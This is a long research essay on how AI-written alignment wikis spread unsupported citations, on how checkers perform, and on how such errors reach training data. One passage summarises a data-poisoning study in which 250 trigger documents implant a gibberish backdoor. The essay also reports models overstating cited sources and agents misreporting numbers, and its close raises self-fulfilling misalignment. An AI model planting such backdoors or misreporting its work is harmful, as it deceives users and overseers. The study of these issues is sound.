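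Part of the drop may come from the method. The software applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so a model that wrote more sentences per citation would lose points even if every citation supported its own sentence. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but published no error rates. The gap between working links and supported claims is large enough to remain even if the judge made many errors, but the exact percentages are less certain.

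The newest test, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), covers models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models and asked six systems whether anyone had studied them. The systems could search for earlier work but couldn't see the papers that answered the questions.

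One question was whether a model that sees a few of a person's past decisions could predict what personal information that person will share. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had been substantially studied and cited a paper that tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history. In total, the six systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or came very close. GPT-6 Astra independently checked these claims and found that 34 overstated the paper. These were the strongest claims in the answers, so the error rate for all citations would be lower.

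The models could often tell that the questions were open. When required to answer yes or no, Astra judged 98% of them unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but also to have a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. An alignment wiki written this way could discourage newcomers from working on questions that nobody has answered.

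Similar errors occur when a model reports its own experiments. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, examined 53 unsupported numbers. In 47 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, run or measure. The Longterm Wiki's mistake about legal AI tools was of the same kind.

One possible cause is that models don't always write from the source they cite. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss examined the internals of a model that retrieves documents and found that whether it added a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

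### Looking references up

Looking up a reference in a catalogue is the simplest check, but its accuracy depends heavily on how the software treats a paper it can't find. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested several methods on correct references and on others that were invented or contained wrong details. They consider 2% a realistic share of bad references at a conference. The last two columns below apply the measured error rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them bad.

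| Method | Bad references missed | Good references flagged | Bad ones caught, of 20 | Good ones flagged, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) | 78% | 4% | 4 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 without lookup | 8% | 16% | 18 | 158 |
| GPT-5.1 searching three catalogues | 3% | 48% | 19 | 468 |
| Rule-based catalogue program | 18% | 5% | 16 | 50 |
| The same program, with Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 1% | 4% | 20 | 36 |

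GPT-5.1 raised so many false alarms because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one catalogue lacked it. Every catalogue has gaps, so software should treat a paper as suspicious only if several catalogues lack it or if the details conflict. The combination in the last row works best, but even then most of the references it flags are good. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based program alongside the benchmark and regard its results as an upper limit.

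Recent papers are also harder to check. Without lookup, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the good references in the main test and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7% of the recent ones, perhaps because its training data included them. Catalogues are also slow to add new papers.

Downloadable tools do worse on real documents. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* tested five on 104 hand-checked references. The tools caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 bad references but wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 good ones. RefChecker, the program that scanned NeurIPS papers for Russinovich and colleagues, missed only one bad reference but flagged 36 good ones. At that rate, an author with 30 good references would have to check about 15 false alarms. The references came from three documents, and some errors arose because software misread the PDFs.

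### Asking several models

Citations can also be checked without a catalogue, by comparing the output of several models. If they independently produce the same title, the paper probably exists, because real titles recur in training data while invented ones vary from one attempt to the next. In Naser's test, 17% of the titles that only one model produced matched a catalogue record, as did 87% of those that two models produced and 96% of those that three or more produced. Asking one model three times helped almost as much. Of the citations that appeared at least twice, 89% matched, compared with 29% of those that appeared once.

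If the totals include papers that models picked from the same supplied list, some of this agreement came from the list. The method also discards titles that only one model names. About one of these is real for every five that are invented, and an obscure or very new paper is likely to be among them. Models may also share errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears. For anyone with internet access, looking up the title is a better check.

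Naser also trained software to recognise bad references by their form alone, using features such as short author lists. Given one matched and one unmatched reference, it ranks the unmatched one as more suspicious 88% of the time, or 83% on average when the references come from a model left out of its training data. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* points out that the software's training labels depend on the study's matching rule. The software has therefore partly learned to spot real references that narrowly failed to match.

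### Judging a claim against its source

Neither lookup nor agreement shows whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. That requires a model that compares the sentence with the paper, as the Longterm Wiki's checker does. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), an entry in a competition to build such checkers, describes four labels: the paper supports the claim, the claim overstates the paper, the paper is on the topic but lacks the evidence, or the paper is irrelevant. A checker's error rate depends on which of these labels count as failures.

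Some of the best measurements come from medicine. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) collected Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. It used HallOumi, an openly available checker, to compare the statements with the pages cited for them. Two people also judged 100 of the statements and considered 33 unsupported and 67 supported. HallOumi missed 3 of the 33 and wrongly flagged 16 of the 67.

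These error rates make it possible to correct the total. HallOumi rated 47.1% of the cited statements as supported. It passes 76.1% of the supported statements and catches 90.9% of the unsupported ones, so the corrected share is

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 57%

With only 100 statements judged by hand, the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 69%. The same formula would work for the Longterm Wiki's audit if someone rechecked a sample of its verdicts.

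*GANDR* (2026) reports on a checker for legal answers, which two annotators with legal training tested on 148 claims. The checker missed 12.5% of the claims they thought needed attention, and about 20% of its flags were wrong. The annotators saw only the claims the software extracted, so its true miss rate may be higher. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found that verifying legal citations remains difficult even when the checker has the right authority.

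Zyskind's newer models did better than HallOumi at avoiding false alarms. On questions made by altering published ones, the models usually had the full text when they rechecked their own claims about how closely cited papers matched. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (missing 13%) and kept 230 of 245 right ones (wrongly flagging 6%). But GPT-6 Astra had decided which claims were wrong, so the results measure only agreement between models.

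### What a checker does to 1,000 citations

Suppose that a wiki has 1,000 citations and that 150 are unsupported, close to the 15% with serious problems in the Longterm Wiki's audit. Assume for illustration that a checker catches 80% of the unsupported citations and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would then catch 120 bad citations (80% of 150), miss 30 and flag about 43 good ones (5% of 850). The table compares this example with the measured rates.

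| Error rates | Bad citations caught | Bad citations left | Good citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 120 | 30 | 43 |
| HallOumi | 136 | 14 | 203 |
| Zyskind's models | 130 | 20 | 52 |

Under the assumed rates, a person has to read the sources for 163 citations instead of 1,000. At ten minutes each, that takes 27 hours instead of 167. If the person corrects every real error among them, the share of unsupported citations falls from 15% to 3%. HallOumi would leave fewer errors but require about 57 hours of reading.

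Reading the flagged citations matters because roughly a quarter of the flags in the assumed case are wrong. Deleting every flagged citation automatically would remove 43 good ones and leave the claims they supported without a source. The share of flags that are wrong also grows as a wiki improves. If only 50 of the 1,000 citations were bad, the same checker would catch 40 of them and flag 48 good ones. The errors the checker misses are probably the subtle ones, such as a finding that holds only for small models but appears on the wiki without that condition.

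### What tools can fix and what needs a reader

Tools can now remove most invented and corrupted references with little effort. The safest approach is to copy every reference from a catalogue and have a person look at any paper that the catalogues don't list. For forum posts and company reports, a program can at least open each link and compare the page's title with the one cited.

Tools can also find many unsupported citations before publication if the model checks each source separately. Zyskind used the models' own yes-or-no judgments and paper checks to fill in a fixed answer template. With the template, 95% of Astra's answers clearly said a question was open, up from 8%. Telling models to state their judgment first helped much less, because the descriptions of earlier work that followed still made the question sound partly answered. A wiki could do something similar by having a model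 reread each cited paper in a fresh session and then correct the sentence that cites it.

A reader still has to settle the doubtful cases and decide whether the source itself is right. For the AI Overviews, Agnoli and colleagues found essentially no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an answer and how accurate it was by physicians' standards. Of all the statements in the overviews, 21% were factual claims with no citation to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), an August survey, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source.

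## Theory and network studies of how errors are copied between documents

A source check can confirm a false claim if the source copied it from somewhere else. Research from long before chatbots shows how this copying can make a single mistake look like the agreed view of many documents.

### How one mistake becomes two sources

The Longterm Wiki wrongly gives 58% to 82% as the error rate of specialised legal AI tools. Stanford HAI reported that range for general-purpose chatbots. Nobody is known to have copied the error, but it could easily gain authority. Suppose someone cites the wiki for the range in a forum post about AI in the courts. A reader who checks the citation will find the claim in the wiki. Later, a researcher asks a search tool how reliable legal AI is. The tool retrieves both the wiki page and the post, and summarises them as two sources that agree. If the researcher publishes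 the summary, the next search may find three sources that agree.

To find the mistake, the researcher would have to follow the post's citation to the wiki and then the wiki's citation to Stanford HAI. If the researcher checked the summary only against the two documents it cites, the claim would look better supported than before.

Wikipedia has been part of real loops like this. In 2009 somebody added the wrong release year, 1991, to its article on the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, and the BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989 as the release year, but editors had trouble removing the error because the BBC is usually a reliable source. They restored the right year only after a television station, KSNV, reported on the case in 2019 and gave them an article to cite.

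Deleting a claim from Wikipedia doesn't always stop it from returning with a citation. In 2007 a Wikipedia editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The sentence disappeared in 2010 but returned in 2015, now with a source dated 2011. In 2023 the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the expression to the 2007 edit.

### What repeated misprints reveal

A shared misprint is usually better evidence of copying than a shared fact, which two authors may have learned independently. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* used misprints to estimate how many of the people who cited a famous physics paper had read it. Of the physics paper's 4,300 citations in a large database, 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

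If each different misprint had one original author, the other 151 citers must have copied theirs. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had read the paper, which makes the share of readers

45 ÷ 196 = 23%

They then built a model in which each new citer finds the paper in an existing reference list and either reads the original or copies the reference. Any citer may also add a new misprint. The model gave 22%, or 17% when they dropped the assumption that the proportion of misprints had stopped changing.

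The weakest step is the inference that someone who copied a reference did not read the paper. An author can read a paper carefully and then paste the reference from somebody else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the paper had little reason to copy. That is much less true now that reference managers are common. Simkin and Roychowdhury also define a reader broadly, including anyone who took the details from a trusted database without opening the paper.

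They also overstated how unlikely coincidences are. They put the chance of accidentally repeating someone's misprint in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000, but a single wrong digit can occur in only 36 ways (four positions with nine wrong digits each). If all 196 misprints were of this kind and evenly spread, each would appear only five or six times, so 78 identical ones are still strong evidence of copying. But some of the rarer repeats may be coincidences, which would make the true share of readers higher than 23%.

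The estimate relies mainly on one famous paper, though Simkin and Roychowdhury report that about a dozen others looked similar. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, they later acknowledged that misprinted citations are not a representative sample, because a smaller share of them come from people who read the original.

Other researchers got very different results. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up to the misprint study, describes how Broadus checked 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misquoted. He found that 34 of them (23%) repeated the book's mistake. Hoerman and Nowicke looked at a misquoted passage and attributed six of seven quotations to copying, but seven is a tiny sample. Simkin and Roychowdhury think Broadus's figure is too low because authors could have copied a correct reference from some third paper. That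 is possible, so nobody knows whether authors copy citations occasionally or routinely.

### A medical claim that grew by citation

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied how papers copied a claim that mattered to patients. The claim was that muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg, a neurologist, collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed the claim, with 675 citations between them on this point. He classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and a colleague checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers.

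Ten of the papers contained the experimental data that mattered most. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the critical papers, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data. The six critical papers received the other 6%, although nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

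Greenberg also traced chains of citations from paper to paper. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive chains, and 63% passed through one review article that contained no new data. Counting chains exaggerates the growth in support, because a new review that cites several older ones creates many chains at once. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold while chains grew 777-fold. But the chains show how heavily the literature depended on a few reviews, since 95% passed through four reviews by one research group.

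Some claims became firmer as authors repeated them. One paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the statement that the deposits come first. Of 37 citations supporting this idea about timing, nine were to papers that did not address it. Greenberg found similar distortions, or selective citing, in eight of nine government-funded grant proposals. A language model can turn a tentative claim into a firm one in a single rewrite.

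Greenberg tested whether the citations justified confidence in the claim, not whether it was true. In 2015 specialists were still debating whether inflammation or degeneration comes first in the disease. Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues, for example, argued for inflammation in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* (2015). Greenberg acknowledges that classifying the text involved judgment. And because he chose one claim to study, the results can't show how common such cases are. They do show why counting papers is a poor way to assess a claim. A search tool that summarised this literature by majority view would have found about 200 articles that presented the claim as likely or established, and a handful with data against it.

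### Catalogue entries without papers

Authors have also copied references to papers that never existed. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes "The art of writing a scientific article", which had almost 400 citations even though neither the article nor its journal was real. According to *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one. Papers then cited it because of careless writing and poor quality control, and possibly a software error.

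Google Scholar can make a fabricated reference look more genuine. Tay explains that when Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. The entry has no abstract or text, but it can still accumulate citations. Many of these entries are for real works, such as print-only books, so an entry doesn't show whether a work is real. Tay thinks OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't create such entries.

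In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding one of these references in a manuscript submitted to the education journal he edits. The manuscript cited a 2021 paper by him, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. A search then turned up the same title in a different journal, dated 2022 and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Tay found that a nonexistent paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to locate the paper, it searched the web and replied that the paper existed, giving as evidence a page from another journal that cited it.

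Zhao and colleagues measured how often references that match no real publication already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. Authors could increasingly be copying fake references from one another, but chatbots could also be giving the same fake reference to authors who have never seen each other's work. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a paper on the Williamson case. The paper argues that models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways.

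The misprint study's reasoning is weaker when authors use language models. Identical errors used to be good evidence of copying, but now they may also come from models that make the same mistake.

### When copies multiply

A simple model shows when copying errors becomes a serious problem. For an error on a page that other notes reuse, the average number of lasting copies is

reusing notes × share that copy the claim unchecked × share of copies left uncorrected

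If 20% of the reusing notes copy the claim without checking it, and 70% of those copies are still uncorrected when others use them, then six reusing notes produce 6 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 new copies of each error. Ten reusing notes produce 10 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 1.4. These inputs are all assumptions, because nobody has measured them for alignment notes. The table shows what happens to 100 initial errors if other authors reuse each copy in the same way.

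| Round of copying | New copies, six reusing notes | New copies, ten reusing notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 140 |
| 2 | 71 | 196 |
| 3 | 59 | 274 |
| 4 | 50 | 384 |
| 5 | 42 | 538 |

At 0.84 copies per error, each round of copying is smaller than the last, so the copying eventually stops, after the 100 errors have produced about 525 copies. At 1.4, each round is larger, and the growth continues until there are no more notes to copy into. The tipping point is one copy per error, which under these assumptions takes just over seven reusing notes. Even at 1.4, about 45% of errors die out by chance if each of ten notes independently has a 14% chance of making a lasting copy.

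Broadus's 23% is close to the 20% assumed here. If Simkin and Roychowdhury are right that almost 80% of citers copy, two later notes reusing each note would be enough for errors to grow. But their figure is for references, and someone who copies a reference may still have checked the claim.

Language models could make growth more likely by making notes easier to write, which increases reuse. But a model that opens the original source for each claim would reduce unchecked copying. If the rate of unchecked copying were 10% instead of 20%, even ten reusing notes would give only 0.7.

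The average number of notes that reuse a page can also be misleading. If 60 notes reuse one page and none reuse the other nine, the average is six, but each error on the popular page produces 8.4 copies in the first round. The influential review in Greenberg's study was heavily reused in this way. An alignment wiki with little time for source checks should start with the pages that other notes use most.

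### Sources that fail together

Two documents can share an error even if neither was copied from the other. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail together, both are wrong 10% of the time, so the second source doesn't help catch errors in the first.

Most real cases are in between. Researchers often use a correlation to measure how strongly errors tend to coincide, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. In this example, the chance that both sources are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09 × the correlation, which is 4.8% at a correlation of 0.42. At that correlation, a reader who trusts the two sources whenever they agree on a yes-or-no question would be wrong in about 5% of those cases, compared with about 1% if the errors were independent.

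The 0.42 figure comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which models judged which of two answers was better. It is the average for leading models from different companies, and the average among Google's Gemini models was almost the same, at 0.40. The average between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore give a more independent second opinion, but it also makes more mistakes. The most independent groups of judges didn't always have the most accurate majority vote.

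Different models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, with mostly ten options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the team accounted for shared developers and designs.

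Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found the same pattern in a specialised subject. They gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98%. A few questions were unfair, for example because they required a document the models didn't have, and these may have added to the shared errors.

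Comparing models two at a time can also understate the risk that all of them fail. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 leading models were wrong together on 16 of 480 questions (about 3%), far more than a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate is rough because it depends on 16 questions, but it held up when the test used only one model from each company.

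*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation comes from the questions rather than the models. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of eight other models averaged 0.90. Some pairs of models may therefore be much more independent than others, and finding out requires testing each pair.

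*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that combining models from different developers didn't reduce shared errors. Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba made more similar mistakes than the two Qwen models did. The biggest gains came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with one that was decisive. The comparison covered only six arrangements, so it doesn't show that changing developers never helps. But it suggests that a wiki such as the Longterm Wiki, which uses Claude to check sources, should choose its checker by testing which errors it misses on citations that people have already judged.

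Most of these tests used fixed questions or evidence. Models that search the web can also share errors because they find the same wrong page. If several chatbots repeated the wiki's range for legal AI tools, that would be no better evidence than one chatbot repeating it.

### Correcting one central page

A central wiki could also make errors easier to remove. If ten forum posts each repeat the wrong range for legal AI tools, ten authors have to correct their posts. If the posts link to a wiki page instead, one edit corrects the range for everyone who follows the link. In the model above, if five of the ten reusing notes only linked to the page, the other five would produce 5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.7 copies per error, and copying would die out instead of growing.

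This works only if readers see the current page. A summary saved before the correction will still contain the error, and a language model that learned the error in training may still repeat it. The wiki therefore needs a public record of corrections and a way to notify people whose notes cite the changed sentence. Notes should also give the date of the page version they cite.

Someone also has to find the error and have the time and authority to fix it. Wikipedia's editors took a decade to correct the error about the Casio watch. A wiki that accepted corrections directly from the researchers it cites could fix errors faster.

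The correction also has to last. A model regenerating a page may search the web, find posts that copied the old error and restore the error, much as "fluffle" returned to Wikipedia with a newer source. To prevent this, the software would have to keep the correction and not count a document as independent support if it relied on the wiki.

A central page also gives everyone the same error until somebody corrects it. The people most likely to notice the error are those who read the original sources first, and there may be fewer of them if the wiki is good enough that most researchers start there.

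## Experiments on training models with model-written text

Errors in public notes can reach later language models through their training text. They spread more slowly this way than when people or models copy them through search and citation, but they are harder to remove. Researchers have also raised the larger fears that models trained on earlier models' text will get steadily worse and that models trained on stories about AI misbehaviour will learn to misbehave. Experiments support both fears only under conditions that alignment notes are unlikely to create. A more likely problem is that models will learn particular false claims about subjects that few other pages cover.

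### From a public page to a trained model

Most training text starts with a crawl, in which software follows links and saves the pages it finds. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a free public archive of such pages. They strip out menus and code, remove duplicates, discard pages that look like junk, and train a model to predict the remaining text. They can also get alignment writing without a crawl, from StampyAI's dataset.

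Filters for training data may not keep out a bad reference page. FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset, consists of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. A tidy, encyclopedia-style page would probably score well even if its citations didn't support its claims.

Training changes billions of numbers inside the model a little at a time, and the effects of one page mix with those of every other, so the model usually can't cite the source of a claim it learned this way. A model that retrieves a page to answer a question uses the current text and can link to it. If Gooen corrects a page of the Longterm Wiki, retrieved answers can improve the next time a model opens that page. Answers that rely on training improve only after a new crawl and a new round of training, and may not improve even then if other pages still repeat the error.

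### How much of the web AI now writes

The best recent estimate is that about 24% of the pages a crawler can reach contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl's archives since 2019. They ran every page through Open Pangram, a free detector, and the English pages through a second detector too. They corrected for false alarms using crawls from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and for misses using texts of known origin. They estimate that the share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with fewer than 5 a year in the two years before.

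*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages in July. The gap is surprising because Bestvater and colleagues also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. One likely reason is that Bestvater and colleagues left out pages with weaker signs of AI writing and didn't correct for pages the detector missed. The 24% has a stated margin of 22.9% to 24.4%, which doesn't cover choices such as how much editing counts.

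New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole:

| Source | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All crawlable pages, August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | over a third |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, since early 2025 | about half |

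The figure for dated pages is less representative than it looks. According to the methodology of the Pew Research Center, where Bestvater works, only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date in their code, and those pages aren't a random subset. However, Pew's researchers cite a study of the Internet Archive by Dolezal and colleagues that found a similar figure, 35%, for new pages.

Graphite, a firm that helps companies rank in search engines, sampled 55,400 articles and listicles and ran them through three commercial detectors, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Marketers mass-produce that sort of page, so Graphite's estimate that half are AI-written may be too high for other new text. Graphite also reports that AI-generated articles largely fail to appear in Google, a finding that could help it sell its services. Its finding that the AI-written share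 of new articles has levelled off is compatible with the growth that Visokay and colleagues measured, because if half of all new pages are AI-written, the AI-written share of the whole web keeps rising as they accumulate.

All of these teams relied at least partly on Pangram's detectors, so an error in Pangram's method could affect every row of the table. Even so, the estimates are all far below the 90% that Europol, the European Union's police agency, forecast for 2026 in a report cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

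AI text is also less common on the sites that others link to most. Visokay and colleagues estimate 11.6% for the most central sites and 27.5% for the least central, which are mostly small businesses, local groups and personal pages. Developers who favour well-known sites will therefore collect less of it. Nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment notes.

### How a model can lose variety

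*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the loop behind the fear that AI text will ruin later models. A developer trains a model on real data, uses it to generate new data, trains the next model on that data, and repeats. The simplest example of such a model is a bell curve, which has only two settings, the average and the variance (how widely values spread around the average).

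Suppose that someone draws n values from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws n values from the new curve, and so on. The fitted variance tends to be slightly too small, because it measures the spread around the sample's own average, and the values lie a little closer to that than to the true average. In expectation, each round multiplies the variance by

1 − 1/n

With 100 values per round, the share of the variance left after 100 rounds is

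0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

That is the average over many runs, and a few runs that stay wide pull it up. In a typical run only about 13% is left. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so the model becomes inaccurate as well as narrow.

The loss of variance affects rare values most. At the start, about 1 in 370 values lie at least three standard deviations from the average. If the variance falls to 37% of its original level, values that far from the average become rarer than one in a million, even if the average hasn't moved. The equivalent in a language model would be the loss of unusual phrasing, minority opinions and obscure facts. Larger samples slow the process greatly. With 10,000 values per round, 99% of the variance would remain after 100 rounds.

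Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to this problem, known as model collapse. They trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one, and the output eventually turned into nonsense. But they replaced the old text with new text in every round, whereas a web crawl mostly adds new pages to old ones.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the original data and add each round's output to it. If every round fits the bell curve to all the values so far, including the first 100, then round k multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100k²). These losses shrink so quickly that about 98% of the variance remains however many rounds follow.

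### What keeps the loop stable

Later work has added conditions to this reply. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains in the training set and how that set grows. It cites work by Barzilai and Shamir (2025) in which keeping the old data prevents collapse only under further mathematical conditions.

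The share of real data seems especially important. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and found that their output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh and real. The share of real data on the web is shrinking. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this by adding real text in every round while its share of the total falls, then counts the rounds until a model's performance drops below a threshold.

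Some results seem to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors grow without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead calls it collapse when a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. If AI text does a large but fixed amount of damage, a model has collapsed by the second definition but not by the first.

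Runaway collapse is unlikely on the open web, where plenty of old text survives. The second definition is more relevant to alignment, because a research topic that people took up in 2026 has no earlier human writing. If models write most of the pages on it, less common views could become rarer in later models' answers. This is an inference from theory and from tests on other data, since these experiments didn't cover individual research topics.

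### How many documents teach a false claim

A false claim can spread without making text less varied. A thousand pages in a thousand styles could all give the same wrong founding date for an organisation. Whether a model learns that date depends on how many pages include it and on the content of other pages.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested the effect of repetition. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and described each in many differently worded documents. They added up to 1,000 documents per fact to the training text of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters.

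On multiple-choice questions about facts they hadn't seen, the models did no better than chance. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents, so going from 10 to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Documents in one language barely helped with questions in another. In the smaller English–Arabic model, one document in the same language as the question helped about as much as 100 in the other language.

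*LMEnt* (2025) found that its model recalled facts more accurately when they appeared often in the training text and when that text named the people or things involved. Reference pages usually name them, while forum posts often say "they" or "the paper".

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 such documents, the number people quote most often, every model learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text, so a tiny percentage can still have an effect.

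But 250 pages may not be enough to make a model assert a given falsehood. The trigger phrase appeared only in those pages, so nothing else in the training text taught the model a different response to it. Producing gibberish on cue is also different from getting a fact wrong. In a related test, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this behavior.

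A model that trains on a false claim in a research note will usually also train on correct claims that contradict it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, compared with the 50% it would have given by copying the frequencies in its training data. When the errors all followed the same false rule, it put 49% on the correct solution, showing no preference for it.

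One other consistent rule had a different effect, and school mathematics in tiny models is very different from research notes. Still, the result is a reason to worry more about one model making the same error on a hundred pages than about many people each making a different one.

### Whether a few thousand pages can matter

Suppose a wiki has 3,000 pages of 1,500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). That is 4.5 million tokens, less than 0.0001% of a training set of 10 trillion. A share this small is very unlikely to change how a model writes or reasons in general, but it could affect the model's answers to narrow questions.

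A model probably won't learn the Longterm Wiki's error about legal AI tools from training, because the error appears on one page and Stanford's own article and paper give the correct figures. An error in a small charity's budget would be riskier. The same software might copy the figure from one record to the charity's page, its funder's page and several dozen pages that compare organisations. If the record is wrong, all of those pages are wrong, and the charity's annual report may be the only text that contradicts them.

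The experiment with invented facts suggests that a few dozen differently worded pages could teach a model something, though much less reliably than a thousand would. The largest commercial models might need fewer, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. Copies in forum posts would add to the number of pages, and removing duplicates before training would only eliminate those with nearly the same wording.

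Nobody seems to have tested this with an alignment wiki, though a first test would take few resources. The Longterm Wiki's source checks have already found records that sources contradict. With web access switched off, a researcher could ask models trained before and after the wiki went online about the facts in those records. If the newer models gave the wiki's wrong answers more often, that would be evidence that they had learned them from the wiki or its copies.

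### Training on stories about bad and good AI

Alignment notes are unusual training text because many of them describe how an AI might deceive people or resist being shut down. Alex Turner argued in a 2025 post, *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, that models could learn from such descriptions how an AI is expected to behave. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

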